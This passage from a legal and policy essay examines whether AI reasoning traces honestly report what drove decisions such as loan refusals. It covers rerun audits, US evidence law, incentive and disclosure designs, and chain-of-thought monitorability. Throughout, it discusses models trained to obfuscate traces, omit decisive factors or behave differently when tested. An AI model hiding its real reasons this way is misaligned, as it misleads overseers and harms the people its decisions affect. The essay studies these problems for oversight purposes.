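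Training can also remove one subject from traces with little effect on a broad set of tests. When Guan and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning three topics in its traces, only one of their 13 evaluations showed a decline. They suspect the effect was small because the topics seldom came up in training. If a developer discouraged its model from mentioning postcodes, a certifier would probably notice only if a test involved postcodes.

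Choosing the tested factors at random makes such preparation harder. Suppose 50 factors in an application could affect a decision, and a developer has trained its model to disclose 40 of them. An auditor who tests five factors at random has a 69% chance of including at least one of the other ten, and testing ten raises the chance to 92%. This works only if the auditor's list includes the factors that matter and each test changes enough decisions to measure. A factor that flips 2% of decisions would provide only about 20 useful cases per 1,000 applications.

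Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI acknowledges this as a possible weakness of its own evaluations. A question with a Stanford professor's hint is easy to recognise as a test. The postcode test is harder to detect because it uses real applications. It also scores the original traces, which the model wrote before anyone chose which detail to change. However, the auditor needs access to the model version that made the original decisions.

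Held-back tests gradually lose their value, because a developer that fails one will want to find out why and can then train for that factor. Applicants gain if its traces then disclose the postcode only when it affected the decision. But if the model learns to mention the postcode in every refusal, the auditor will discover this only by also checking refusals in which the postcode made no difference.

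## How a court could judge whether stated reasons were the real ones

American employment law already has a well-developed method for judging whether an employer's stated reasons were the real ones, and many federal courts also use it in credit cases. A judge compares the stated reason with how the employer treated other people and with the rest of the evidence. A court could test the reasons in a trace from a lender's model in much the same way.

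### How courts test an employer's reasons

Percy Green, a Black mechanic, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in 1964 and joined protests against its treatment of Black workers. When the company later advertised for mechanics, it turned him down, citing his part in an illegal protest that blocked roads to its plant. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out three steps for such cases:

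1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a protected group, that he was qualified, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for rejecting him.
3. The applicant tries to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one.

The Court said that it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious.

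The second step is easy for an employer, which has to produce evidence of a reason but doesn't have to persuade the court that the reason was the real one. In the loan example, the lender could point to the trace and say that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was too high. The applicant would then have to prove that this was not why the model refused her.

In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), a company dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, and said that he had kept inaccurate attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate, and a jury found that the company had dismissed him because of his age. An appeals court overturned the verdict, but the Supreme Court ruled for Reeves, holding that a jury may infer discrimination from the first-step evidence together with proof that the employer's stated reason is false. The jury doesn't have to draw that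 inference, since an employer might also lie to hide something embarrassing but lawful.

A postcode is not a protected characteristic, so to prove discrimination the loan applicant would have to connect it to one, such as race. She has a simpler claim under Regulation B, which a lender breaches if its notice leaves out a principal reason for its decision, even a lawful one.

Regulation B also helps a rejected applicant when the lender sincerely believed an inaccurate reason. In employment cases, many courts ask only whether the employer honestly believed its reason. A lender that copied an AI's reasoning trace into its denial letter may have believed every word, so a court using that test might find no pretext. But the notice would still be inaccurate, and Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be accurate.

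### A contrived reason for a census question

A respectable reason may not be the real one. In 2018, US Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

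Courts normally judge a government agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could reasonably have chosen to add a citizenship question to the census. But it rejected his explanation, by five votes to four, because the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back to the department for a genuine explanation.

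The loan trace has a similar fault. A high debt ratio is an ordinary reason to refuse credit, but it may not have been the reason for this refusal. The Court also said, however, that a stated reason does not fail just because the agency had other, unstated reasons. A lender might rely on this if both the debt ratio and the postcode counted against a borderline applicant, but that argument should fail under Regulation B, which would require the notice to name both.

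### What carries over to a model

Green would have needed to find white workers whose conduct resembled his, and an employer can nearly always point to some other difference between two people. With a model, the applicant's expert can create the comparison by submitting the same application with only the postcode changed, thousands of times if necessary, which no court has ever been able to do with a human manager.

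Questioning the decision-maker works less well when it is a model. A lawyer can ask a manager what she remembers, but a model normally keeps no memory of a decision afterwards. If someone asks it months later why it refused a loan, it writes a new explanation from whatever documents they give it. Rane concludes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that nobody can yet rely on models' explanations to understand what caused their behaviour, and recommends studying the models' behaviour and internal workings.

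Courts often treat changing explanations as a sign of pretext. A model's explanations can change by chance from one run to the next, so a change is weaker evidence of pretext than it would be from a manager. The evidence would be stronger if the lender's letter gave a different reason from the trace, because the lender, or a system it chose, must have made the change.

A court could also look for documents like those that exposed the census decision. The companies involved will have records of the instructions they gave the model, how they trained it, and why they chose one version over another. An email asking engineers to stop the model from mentioning neighbourhoods would reveal more than anything the model could write about itself.

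### Traces as evidence of knowledge and intent

Rerunning the application can show what caused the refusal, but many legal claims also depend on what someone knew or intended. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's reports lead an unbiased manager to dismiss someone. A loan officer who trusts a biased model is in a similar position to that manager. But the ruling depended on the supervisor's motive, and it is not settled whether a model can legally have a motive.

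In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that courts could infer an AI agent's mental state from observable facts, as they already do for people. One possible rule they suggest is to treat an agent as knowing any information it was given for the task. Under that rule, a court would treat the loan model as knowing the applicant's postcode because it was on the form, regardless of what was in the trace.

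O'Keefe and colleagues also propose using traces as evidence. If an agent writes in its trace that an action will have a particular result, this is good evidence that the agent knew it would. That knowledge can support a finding of intent, because American tort law treats people as intending results they know are substantially certain. Under the proposal, courts could weigh the trace together with the agent's instructions, its usual behaviour and scientific evidence about its internal workings.

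Two other proposals depend less on what the model writes. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would have courts examine three features of how an AI system operates:

- its pursuit of goals, as a substitute for intent
- its predictions, as a substitute for foresight
- its safety design, as a substitute for the standard of care

They would then map how the developer, the lender and others contributed to the result, so that a court could divide the blame among them. In the loan case, the map could distinguish a developer's training the model to favour some districts from a lender's telling it to consider location.

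In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose: the system's autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, its opacity, and the setting in which a company uses it. A model that makes one decision per application shows little persistence, but Gervais and Nay would accept weaker evidence of intent in finance because the risks are high. Responsibility would still fall on people and companies, not on the model.

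Gervais and Nay suggest that courts may draw conclusions against a defendant that controls a system but cannot explain or reconstruct its behaviour. This opacity factor could become a legal reward for reasoning traces. A lender might reply that its model explains every decision in plain English. If a court accepted that, a readable trace would protect the lender whether or not it was accurate. The court could avoid this by asking whether the lender can reproduce the decision and show what would change it.

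### Incriminating and clean traces

O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that courts should be cautious about inferring innocence from a trace with no guilty statements, because it is unclear how accurately traces reflect what a model is doing. A trace containing "this district is risky, so refuse" would therefore be stronger evidence of guilt than a trace about debts alone would be of innocence.

Simple probability supports this. Suppose that traces mention the postcode in a share d of the cases where it mattered, and in a share f of the cases where it did not. Reading the trace changes the odds that the postcode mattered as follows:

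- if the trace mentions the postcode, multiply the odds by d / f
- if it does not, multiply the odds by (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Suppose a model's trace mentions a factor 25% of the time when the model used it (d) and 2% of the time when it did not (f). A mention then multiplies the odds that the model used the factor by 12.5, while a trace that doesn't mention it lowers those odds by less than a quarter. These effects depend on the model's values of d and f. If f were also 25%, a mention would not change the odds. If tests showed that d was 90% and f was still 2%, a trace without a mention would cut the odds by about nine tenths and would be real evidence for the lender.

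A court also needs to read an incriminating trace in full. In the refund example, a lawyer could quote the agent's first thought and leave out its second. When one party introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the opposing party have the rest admitted if fairness requires it.

An obvious objection is that this asymmetry also rewards clean traces. Even if a clean trace is no defence, it gives the applicant nothing to quote. Suppose that an applicant can win €20,000 by proving that her postcode decided the outcome. A trace that admits this costs the lender the full amount. A clean trace costs it money only if someone reruns the application, which happens with probability p. If a court adds a penalty S for the omission, the lender's expected costs are:

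- trace that admits the influence = €20,000
- clean trace = p × (€20,000 + S)

The objection is right, because with no penalty and a 20% chance of a rerun, the clean trace costs only €4,000. Removing its advantage would take a penalty of €80,000, or €5,000 if the chance of a rerun were 80%. Refusing to treat clean traces as proof of innocence is sensible, but it does little to discourage companies from producing them unless reruns are common.

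Hearsay law already has a similar asymmetry. A litigant can generally use an opponent's earlier statements against them, but needs a specific exception to use their own as proof that what they said was true. The rule covers only statements by people, so traces fall outside it. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending the rule to statements by AI. If courts did so and also treated the lender's model as speaking for the lender, the applicant could freely use its trace against the lender, but the lender would need an exception to use it as proof that the stated reasons were true.

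The most likely hearsay exception is for routine business records. It does not apply if the opponent shows that the way the record was made suggests it is untrustworthy. Evidence that a developer had trained the model to avoid awkward statements would help the applicant show this.

### Daubert and proposed Rule 707

Expert evidence must pass a separate check in American federal courts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to examine whether an expert's method is reliable. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the side offering the expert to show that the evidence more likely than not meets the rule's reliability requirements.

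No federal rule clearly applies this check when a party presents an AI system's output without an expert. Bellin's example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A bank employee could likewise read out a trace as the explanation for a refusal without knowing how reliable traces are.

Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first version in August 2025, held two hearings, and received more than 70 written comments (*Meeting Agenda*, 2026). Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" but decided not to put it forward.

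The rewritten version would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A draft note to the rule tells judges to ask whether:

- someone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- anyone can reproduce or audit its output
- independent evaluators, and the other side, have access to it

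If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually reject the evidence unless an expert can show by other means, such as validation studies, that the error rate is low.

The rule is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the committee's plan for an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

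If the rule took effect, how it applied to a trace would depend on why someone offered the trace. A lender that used a trace to prove why the model refused a loan would be offering an explanation of how a complex system works, which normally requires an expert. The lender would have to show that the model's traces reliably report what drives its decisions, which few lenders could do today. An applicant who used the trace only to show what the model wrote would probably not have to meet the same standard.

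### Whether faithfulness tests would qualify

Changing one input is the test from the previous section most likely to satisfy *Daubert*. The statistics are standard, and Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues have measured how often their version finds planted biases. Courts also know the basic idea, because investigators have long sent matched pairs of testers to landlords to see whether race changes the response.

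The expert could conclude from the test only that this version of the model refused the application far more often with one postcode than with another. The test could not show that anyone intended the result, or that the rest of the trace was accurate.

Hint tests would be harder to get admitted. Young's results depended on the scoring method, so opposing lawyers would ask which standard the expert had followed. *Daubert* also requires evidence to fit the question in dispute, and a model's response to a Stanford professor's opinion is little evidence of whether it used one person's postcode. A judge might still admit hint tests only to show that, for this model, a trace that doesn't mention a factor is weak evidence that the factor played no part.

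Tests that remove steps from a trace, or that examine activity inside the model, are probably not ready to decide a case alone. Different step-removal tests can disagree, and researchers have not established error rates for tests of internal activity on large commercial models. Either kind of test could still support the result of a rerun.

### A sequence for the loan case

An American court could combine these rules in a dispute over the refused loan. Once the lender expects a claim, it should preserve the application exactly as the model received it, the instructions, the settings, the output, and any trace or summary it has. It should also record which model version made the decision. ComplexDiscovery notes that some logs record only that "the service answered", which would leave an expert unsure what to test.

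If a commercial developer holds the raw trace and the model, the lender should immediately ask it to keep both, and the applicant can seek a court order requiring the developer to produce them. Developers retire old versions, so a careful lender would secure continued access in its contract. If the version is no longer available, an expert could test the nearest surviving one, but the result would carry less weight. Gervais and Nay's suggestion would let the court presume that the lost evidence was unfavorable to a lender that had controlled the system. Rule 37(e), described earlier, generally allows that presumption only when the evidence was destroyed deliberately.

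The applicant would then make a modest opening case, as in *McDonnell Douglas*. She might show that her finances met the lender's published criteria and that people with similar finances elsewhere got loans. She shouldn't have to prove at this stage that the trace is false, because she needs the test to prove it.

Neither side should run the test alone. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 lets a party test or sample an opponent's electronic information, and Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, who could work on the lender's system under a confidentiality order. Both sides would agree beforehand which details to change and how many runs to make, so that neither could keep trying until it got a result it liked. The alternative postcodes should be a random sample from the lender's market, so that the applicant's side couldn't simply choose the most favoured street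 in the city.

Suppose that the expert runs the application 100 times with her own postcode and 100 times with others. The expert can then calculate the smallest share of her refusals that the postcode must have caused, as in the previous section. Civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not, so the burden could shift when the whole 95% interval for this share lies above 50%:

| Refusals with her postcode | Refusals with others | Minimum share due to the postcode (95% interval) | Consequence |
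|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 98% (92% to 99%) | The lender must answer |
| 90 | 30 | 67% (55% to 75%) | The lender must answer |
| 60 | 40 | 33% (11% to 50%) | Evidence for her, but no shift |
| 95 | 93 | 2% (0% to 9%) | Her claim about the postcode probably fails |

Under this threshold, her postcode must at least double the chance of refusal. There is a precedent in *Daubert*. When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

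The lender could answer that the new postcodes clashed with another detail, such as the applicant's rent, and ask for a corrected test. It might instead use records of what a loan officer reviewed, and for how long, to prove that the officer had reached the decision independently. Or it might show a lawful reason for considering location, such as the value of a mortgaged house. That reason could defeat a discrimination claim, but it would also confirm that the notice should have mentioned location.

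The lender should not be able to answer with the trace alone, because the test has cast doubt on the trace's accuracy. It should not be able to answer by asking the model for a new explanation either. If it wants credit because the trace doesn't mention postcodes, it should have to show how often this version of the model mentions them when they affect its decision.

Judges could do most of this under existing rules, but they probably could not fully shift the burden. Under Rule 301, an ordinary presumption in a federal civil case requires the other side only to produce evidence and does not move the burden of persuasion. A legislature would have to act to make the lender prove that the postcode did not decide the outcome. Rane supports presumptions of this general kind against AI developers, because developers know far more about their systems than the people those systems affect. Developers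 could rebut the presumptions with independent tests on realistic cases.

If the lender had no good answer, the census case suggests part of a remedy. The court could order the lender to send an accurate notice and decide the application again without the postcode. The applicant's debts might still justify a refusal, but she would know what she had to change.

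## Rules that would reward accuracy instead of appearance

A court reruns a refused loan application only after someone has sued, and most refused applicants never sue. But a rule that developers know about in advance could change how they train and test their models. Lawmakers could give legal credit only for traces that pass independent tests, or only to companies that keep their raw traces and declare any training on them. They could also require developers to publish measurements of their traces, punish false claims about traces, or give no credit for traces at all.

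### Credit for passing independent tests

Under this design, an outside examiner takes a random sample of real decisions, chooses which details to change and reruns the model. The company earns the credit if its traces mostly cited the details that affected the decisions and left out those that didn't. A clear trace alone earns nothing, so polishing the text would waste money unless it also helped the traces pass.

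In the earlier example with invented figures, a regulator had to test about 36% of cases before accuracy paid better than polish. The job gets much easier if the credit depends on the model version and not on each case. The test in that example failed 70% of unfaithful traces and 10% of faithful ones, so in a sample of 100 cases it would fail about 70 or about 10, and an examiner could hardly confuse the two. Suppose that a version which fails loses the year's credit of €3 million and brings a penalty of €4 million, and that the chance of an audit in any year is a. The expected gains, in millions of euros, are:

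- polished but unfaithful traces = 2.5 − 7a
- faithful traces = 1

Accuracy pays better once a exceeds 1.5 / 7, or about 21%. Auditing each developer one year in four, with 100 cases each time, would be enough no matter how many decisions its model made. But a larger sample only averages out random errors, so it wouldn't help if the test always missed the same kind of omission.

The examiner needs the original applications and traces, the model version that made the decisions, and a list of factors that the company has not seen. Similar outside checks already have support from Fathom, the group behind California's SB 813, and from Ramakrishnan, who wants neutral experts to check whether developers investigate risks. Neither has proposed rewarding faithful traces.

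The main danger is that judges would trust the certificate too much, as they trusted employers' anti-discrimination procedures. A model could pass tests for postcodes and religion and still react to applicants' names. The law could reduce this danger by limiting the certificate's legal benefit to the factors the examiner tested. A lender whose model passed the postcode test could then use the result in a dispute about postcodes, but not in one about names.

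### Credit for keeping raw traces and declaring training

A cheaper design attaches two conditions to the credit. The company must keep the raw traces for as long as someone could sue over the decisions, and the developer must disclose any training that rewarded or penalised the text of the traces. A bank that showed applicants a flattering summary would know that an opponent in a lawsuit might compare it with the raw trace. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison today. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* notes that they have few tools to assess how faithful a summary is to the trace, let alone how faithful the trace is to the model's reasoning.

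Lawmakers would have to define what counts as training on a trace. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* divides the reward in reinforcement learning into a part that depends only on the final output, such as passing a program's tests, and a part that depends only on the trace, such as a penalty from a monitor. If developers had to declare only the second part, they could leave out penalties on answers, which can spill over into traces. They could also leave out fine-tuning on edited traces and choosing which version to release by how tidy its traces are. The declaration should cover all of these.

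Checking the form is harder than writing it. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) prefer measuring the traces themselves, because outsiders often cannot verify what pressure training put on the traces and developers treat their training methods as trade secrets. A regulator with legal powers could do better, for instance by sampling what the reward code received. Tests of the finished model would help detect only crude violations. Guan and colleagues could pick out simple models they had trained to obfuscate their traces, but their tests mostly missed the penalty on three topics described earlier.

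This design should suit the Frontier Model Forum, because companies would store the raw traces without publishing them.

The best objection to requiring developers to declare training on reasoning traces is that it could penalize those that check and report honestly. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed accidental training on traces because they had looked for it, while a developer that never looked could declare in good faith that it had done none. The rule should therefore require a reasonable search and let a developer that finds an error correct its declaration without losing past credit. It should require only a declaration, because a ban on training on traces would block the kind of reward Cheah and colleagues studied, which made explanations more accurate, along with the harmful kinds.

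### Published measurements

Davies and Bearman's proposal belongs to a third design, which makes developers report how good their traces are. The original version, which Davies and Oliver Guest presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, had four indicators:

- **Naturalness** is whether a person can read the trace without help. In July the measure was the share of the trace that counted as human language. An update in November replaced it with a score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which comes from an AI grader calibrated against human ratings.
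- **Faithfulness** is whether the trace reflects the computation behind the answer. It needs several tests: adding hints, altering steps, and rewording the trace to see whether its exact wording carried hidden information.
- **Detection** is how well a monitoring system catches harmful behaviour. Developers would report the share that gets past it.
- **Uplift** is how much better a monitor does when it can read the trace than when it sees only the model's actions. If it catches 60% of incidents from actions alone and 85% with the trace, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

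The July version also called for outside access to raw traces. The November update makes this access a fifth indicator and extends it to details of the model's architecture, so that qualified outsiders can check the other four. Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which the project had scored for qualities such as informativeness and ease of verification. The scores are mostly the researchers' own judgement, though they consulted about ten experts.

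Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which runs to mid-October 2026, found that all three fully disclosed uplift and only partly disclosed everything else. Developers often got a partial mark because they had reported on only one subject, or in a research paper instead of the document released with the model. None published a full set of faithfulness tests, and Google DeepMind did not report faithfulness systematically in its safety reports. The three also define and measure these properties differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

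Davies and Bearman regret this lack of common standards, but they decline to prescribe particular tests because developers could train for them and better ones may appear. These aims conflict, so a regulator that attached money to the figures would probably have to keep some of the tests fixed and others secret.

The indicators were designed to catch dangerous AI agents and would help the refused loan applicant less. Her trace would score 4 for naturalness. Detection and uplift figures come largely from tests of sabotage and similar misconduct, so a developer could report excellent results for a model that never mentioned postcodes. Only a faithfulness test that varied facts like those in her application would help her.

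Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) concerns how much reasoning a model could do without writing any of it down. Its main measure is opaque serial depth, the longest series of dependent calculations that a model can complete without passing through something readable, such as a trace. In an ordinary model, the number of layers sets this depth. A design that ran its calculations through the same layers four times before writing each token would have roughly four times the depth.

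Redwood Research proposes that companies publish this figure as a multiple of the depth of some open-weight model. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including prototypes that only employees use. Outside evaluators could check the figure without seeing the model's design, by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false figures. Companies could also report how well their models perform without written reasoning, and whether that ability is growing faster than their general ability.

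Under the proposal, companies would also share evidence about monitorability with outside experts, ideally from stress tests in which researchers instruct or train a model to misbehave without revealing it in the trace. Companies would publish a policy on how much monitorability they would give up for better performance.

Disclosure influences developers' choices mostly by affecting their reputations. It can also reassure a developer that takes on the burden of keeping its traces readable that its competitors are doing the same. But a developer can publish a bad figure and release the model anyway. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which it reported showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Davies and Bearman accept that reputation may not be enough, but reply that nobody can respond to a decline they cannot see. The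 figures would have a more direct use in court, where they could help a judge decide how much weight to give a trace that doesn't mention postcodes.

### Penalties for false claims

A company that advertises a model as explainable makes a testable claim. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act against false statements to investors. Both have already acted over claims about AI. In 2024, two investment advisers agreed to pay the SEC $400,000 in total over exaggerated claims about their use of AI. In 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text.

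An official could ask what evidence a company had when it promised to show "exactly why the model decided." This takes far less work than testing traces one at a time. A developer that expects the question will either test its traces or drop the promise.

Private claimants have a harder time. DLA Piper's *Explainability, misrepresentation, and the commercialization of artificial intelligence* (2024) connects explainability with negligent misrepresentation, a claim for careless false statements. The claimant has to prove a special relationship with the speaker, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. A hospital that bought diagnostic software because of a promise about its traces might prove all of this. The loan applicant might prove reliance and loss if she paid off debts because of the reason the bank gave and the bank refused her again,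 but she would still have to prove the special relationship.

The same area of law can also reward traces. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises businesses, argues that an explanation protects a company because a user who sees how an output came about has less excuse for trusting it blindly. The firm says the explanation must be reliable, but the protection would encourage accuracy only if courts enforced that condition.

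Companies can easily avoid penalties for false claims by saying nothing specific and adding a disclaimer, so penalties alone might produce vaguer advertising without improving the traces. Penalties would work better alongside a rule that gave credit only for a precise written claim, such as "when a postcode caused a refusal, this version's traces listed it as the cause at least 80% of the time". A company that made the claim without testing it would risk a penalty.

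### No credit for traces

Lawmakers could also disregard traces and hold companies liable for what their models do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's building contractor did better work without a bonus for punctuality, and a developer that gains nothing from a good-looking trace may likewise not try to produce one. The enforcer would only have to establish that the decision was unlawful or harmful, and rerunning the model can often show this without using its trace. But developers would still have an incentive to keep traces free of anything an opponent could quote.

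The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. She says that models simple enough to read often perform as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. One of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use.

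Rudin suggests that the law could forbid opaque models for some high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternative was. A reasoning trace differs from the explanations she had in mind, because the model writes it before answering and may use it. But her remedy fits lending well, since the points on a scorecard determine the result.

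It fits less well where the evidence is free text. A bank could have a language model read the applicant's documents and fill in fields such as income and debts, which a scorecard would then use to make the decision. The postcode might still influence what the model wrote in the fields, but an examiner could check them against the documents. In the missed-tumour case, most of the task is deciding which facts in a long medical record matter, so using a simple formula for the last step would help little.

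### Reasoning that leaves no trace

Strict rules about traces give developers a reason to stop producing traces. Some of this shift is happening without legal pressure. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a trace "is greatly expanded". Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that the model seemed to write out less of its reasoning. Other press reports said it used a looped design, which repeats its internal calculations before writing, although OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, but said its traces were still legible and informative.

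The trend probably goes beyond one architecture. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study at OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined two rough indicators: how well a model reasons without a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Better basic language prediction and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) likewise reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the models it tested before release.

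Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), treat this as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept readable reasoning, but each developer fears losing to a competitor that drops it. They propose three remedies: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic rules and international agreements. Which remedy would be enough depends on the "monitorability tax", their term for what a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. A small tax might need only a voluntary agreement, while a large one could require governments to act together. Whatever the size of the tax, they recommend that developers publish monitorability tests, governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and researchers look for ways to monitor future model designs.

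Delaney has since become less sure. In an informal poll of technical safety researchers, the median guess was that unreadable reasoning would eventually be ten times as efficient, though the guesses varied enormously. Delaney suspects that no agreement would hold if the gap were more than about three times. An agreement that collapsed after a few years could backfire, since companies would rush to apply huge amounts of computing power to the designs it had held back, and capabilities might jump. Delaney still leans towards preserving readable traces, because a few more years of insight into how models reason would be valuable.

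Researchers also disagree about what a restriction should cover. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion of reasoning in a model's internal numbers, opens with a proposal to test whether a monitor can catch sabotage. Companies could use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught, even when researchers had drawn out its full abilities. The monitor could read traces or examine the model's internals, so developers would be free to choose their designs.

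A reply in the same discussion favours restricting the architecture too. By the time a company can test a model, it has already paid for the training, and its staff will argue for whichever reading of the evidence lets them release it. The damage may also appear only as a faster rise in unwritten reasoning over several generations, when the company already depends on the design. The proposal's defender answers that a design is easier to stop once there is evidence against it. Both points seem right, which favours Redwood Research's approach of reporting depth early, before anyone has to decide on a ban.

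Trace credit is unlikely to determine whether the largest developers keep readable traces. If a company spends €500 million a year on running its models and an unreadable design is 10% cheaper, switching saves it €50 million, far more than the €3 million of credit in the earlier example. Such a company would switch mainly to save money, not because the tests were strict, and even generous credit would not stop it. The credit could matter more to a bank, which would earn it directly and could choose a supplier whose models still write traces. Governments could add to this demand by buying only models that meet a standard of monitorability.

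A strict rule on traces does the most harm where developers can escape it by producing none. Lawmakers can limit this harm by ensuring that a company without traces is no better off in court than one with imperfect traces. The company without traces should owe the applicant the same explanation and face the same rerun of her case. If it can't account for the result, the court could hold that against it, as Gervais and Nay suggest. Penalties for failing a test should also stay moderate, so that they don't lead honest developers to stop producing traces.

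### Laws that could carry these designs

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already mentions reasoning traces several times. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code is one voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The code's safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such developers, according to their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

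Under this chapter, developers give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and the traces, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Developers also report to the AI Office anything that changes how well safety measures work, and the chapter gives the example of a trace that has become harder for people to read. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that this reporting rule turns a request researchers made in 2025 into a filing with a named recipient.

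The code covers faithfulness as well as legibility. It lists unfaithful traces among the undesirable tendencies that developers might prevent by filtering training data, and it mentions traces "representative of the model's 'inner workings'" as one way to make test results more reliable. Its weakness is that developers must share traces only "if available", so a developer whose model wrote none would have none to share, though it would still have to describe the architecture in its report. The chapter is about large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a single unfair refusal falls outside its main concerns.

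California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities and measures against those capabilities, among other topics, but it doesn't have to cover reasoning traces. The law also protects whistleblowers, which could help outsiders verify what developers declare about training (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). An August 2025 draft banned false statements (Stanford Law School, *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis*, 2025), and the final law kept a ban on false statements about catastrophic risks and compliance with the framework. A developer that wrote in its framework that it never trains on traces, and then knowingly did so, could face a civil penalty enforced by the state's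 attorney general (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, a first among the states according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). As in California, traces seem to matter under these laws mainly where a developer's own framework relies on them. If a developer promised to monitor traces, an Illinois auditor could check whether it did.

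These state laws address catastrophic risks, which SB 53, for example, defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The laws could improve public knowledge of a model's traces, but they would not give the loan applicant or the patient a claim. Rules for lending and for high-risk systems are more relevant to their cases.

| Existing law | Design it could carry | What lawmakers or officials would have to add |
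|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published measurements | Faithfulness figures that the public can see, and a duty to report opaque serial depth |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Published measurements, for the banks and hospitals that use a model | Guidance that a system's limitations include how often its traces omit factors that mattered |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Declarations about training, with penalties for false ones | Traces as a required topic in safety frameworks |
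| Illinois audits (from 2028) | Outside checks of those declarations | Access for auditors to training records and raw traces |
| California's SB 813 | Credit for passing independent tests | A legal benefit for certified models, limited to the factors tested |
| Regulation B | Independent tests of credit decisions, or no credit for traces | Routine reruns of refused applications by examiners |

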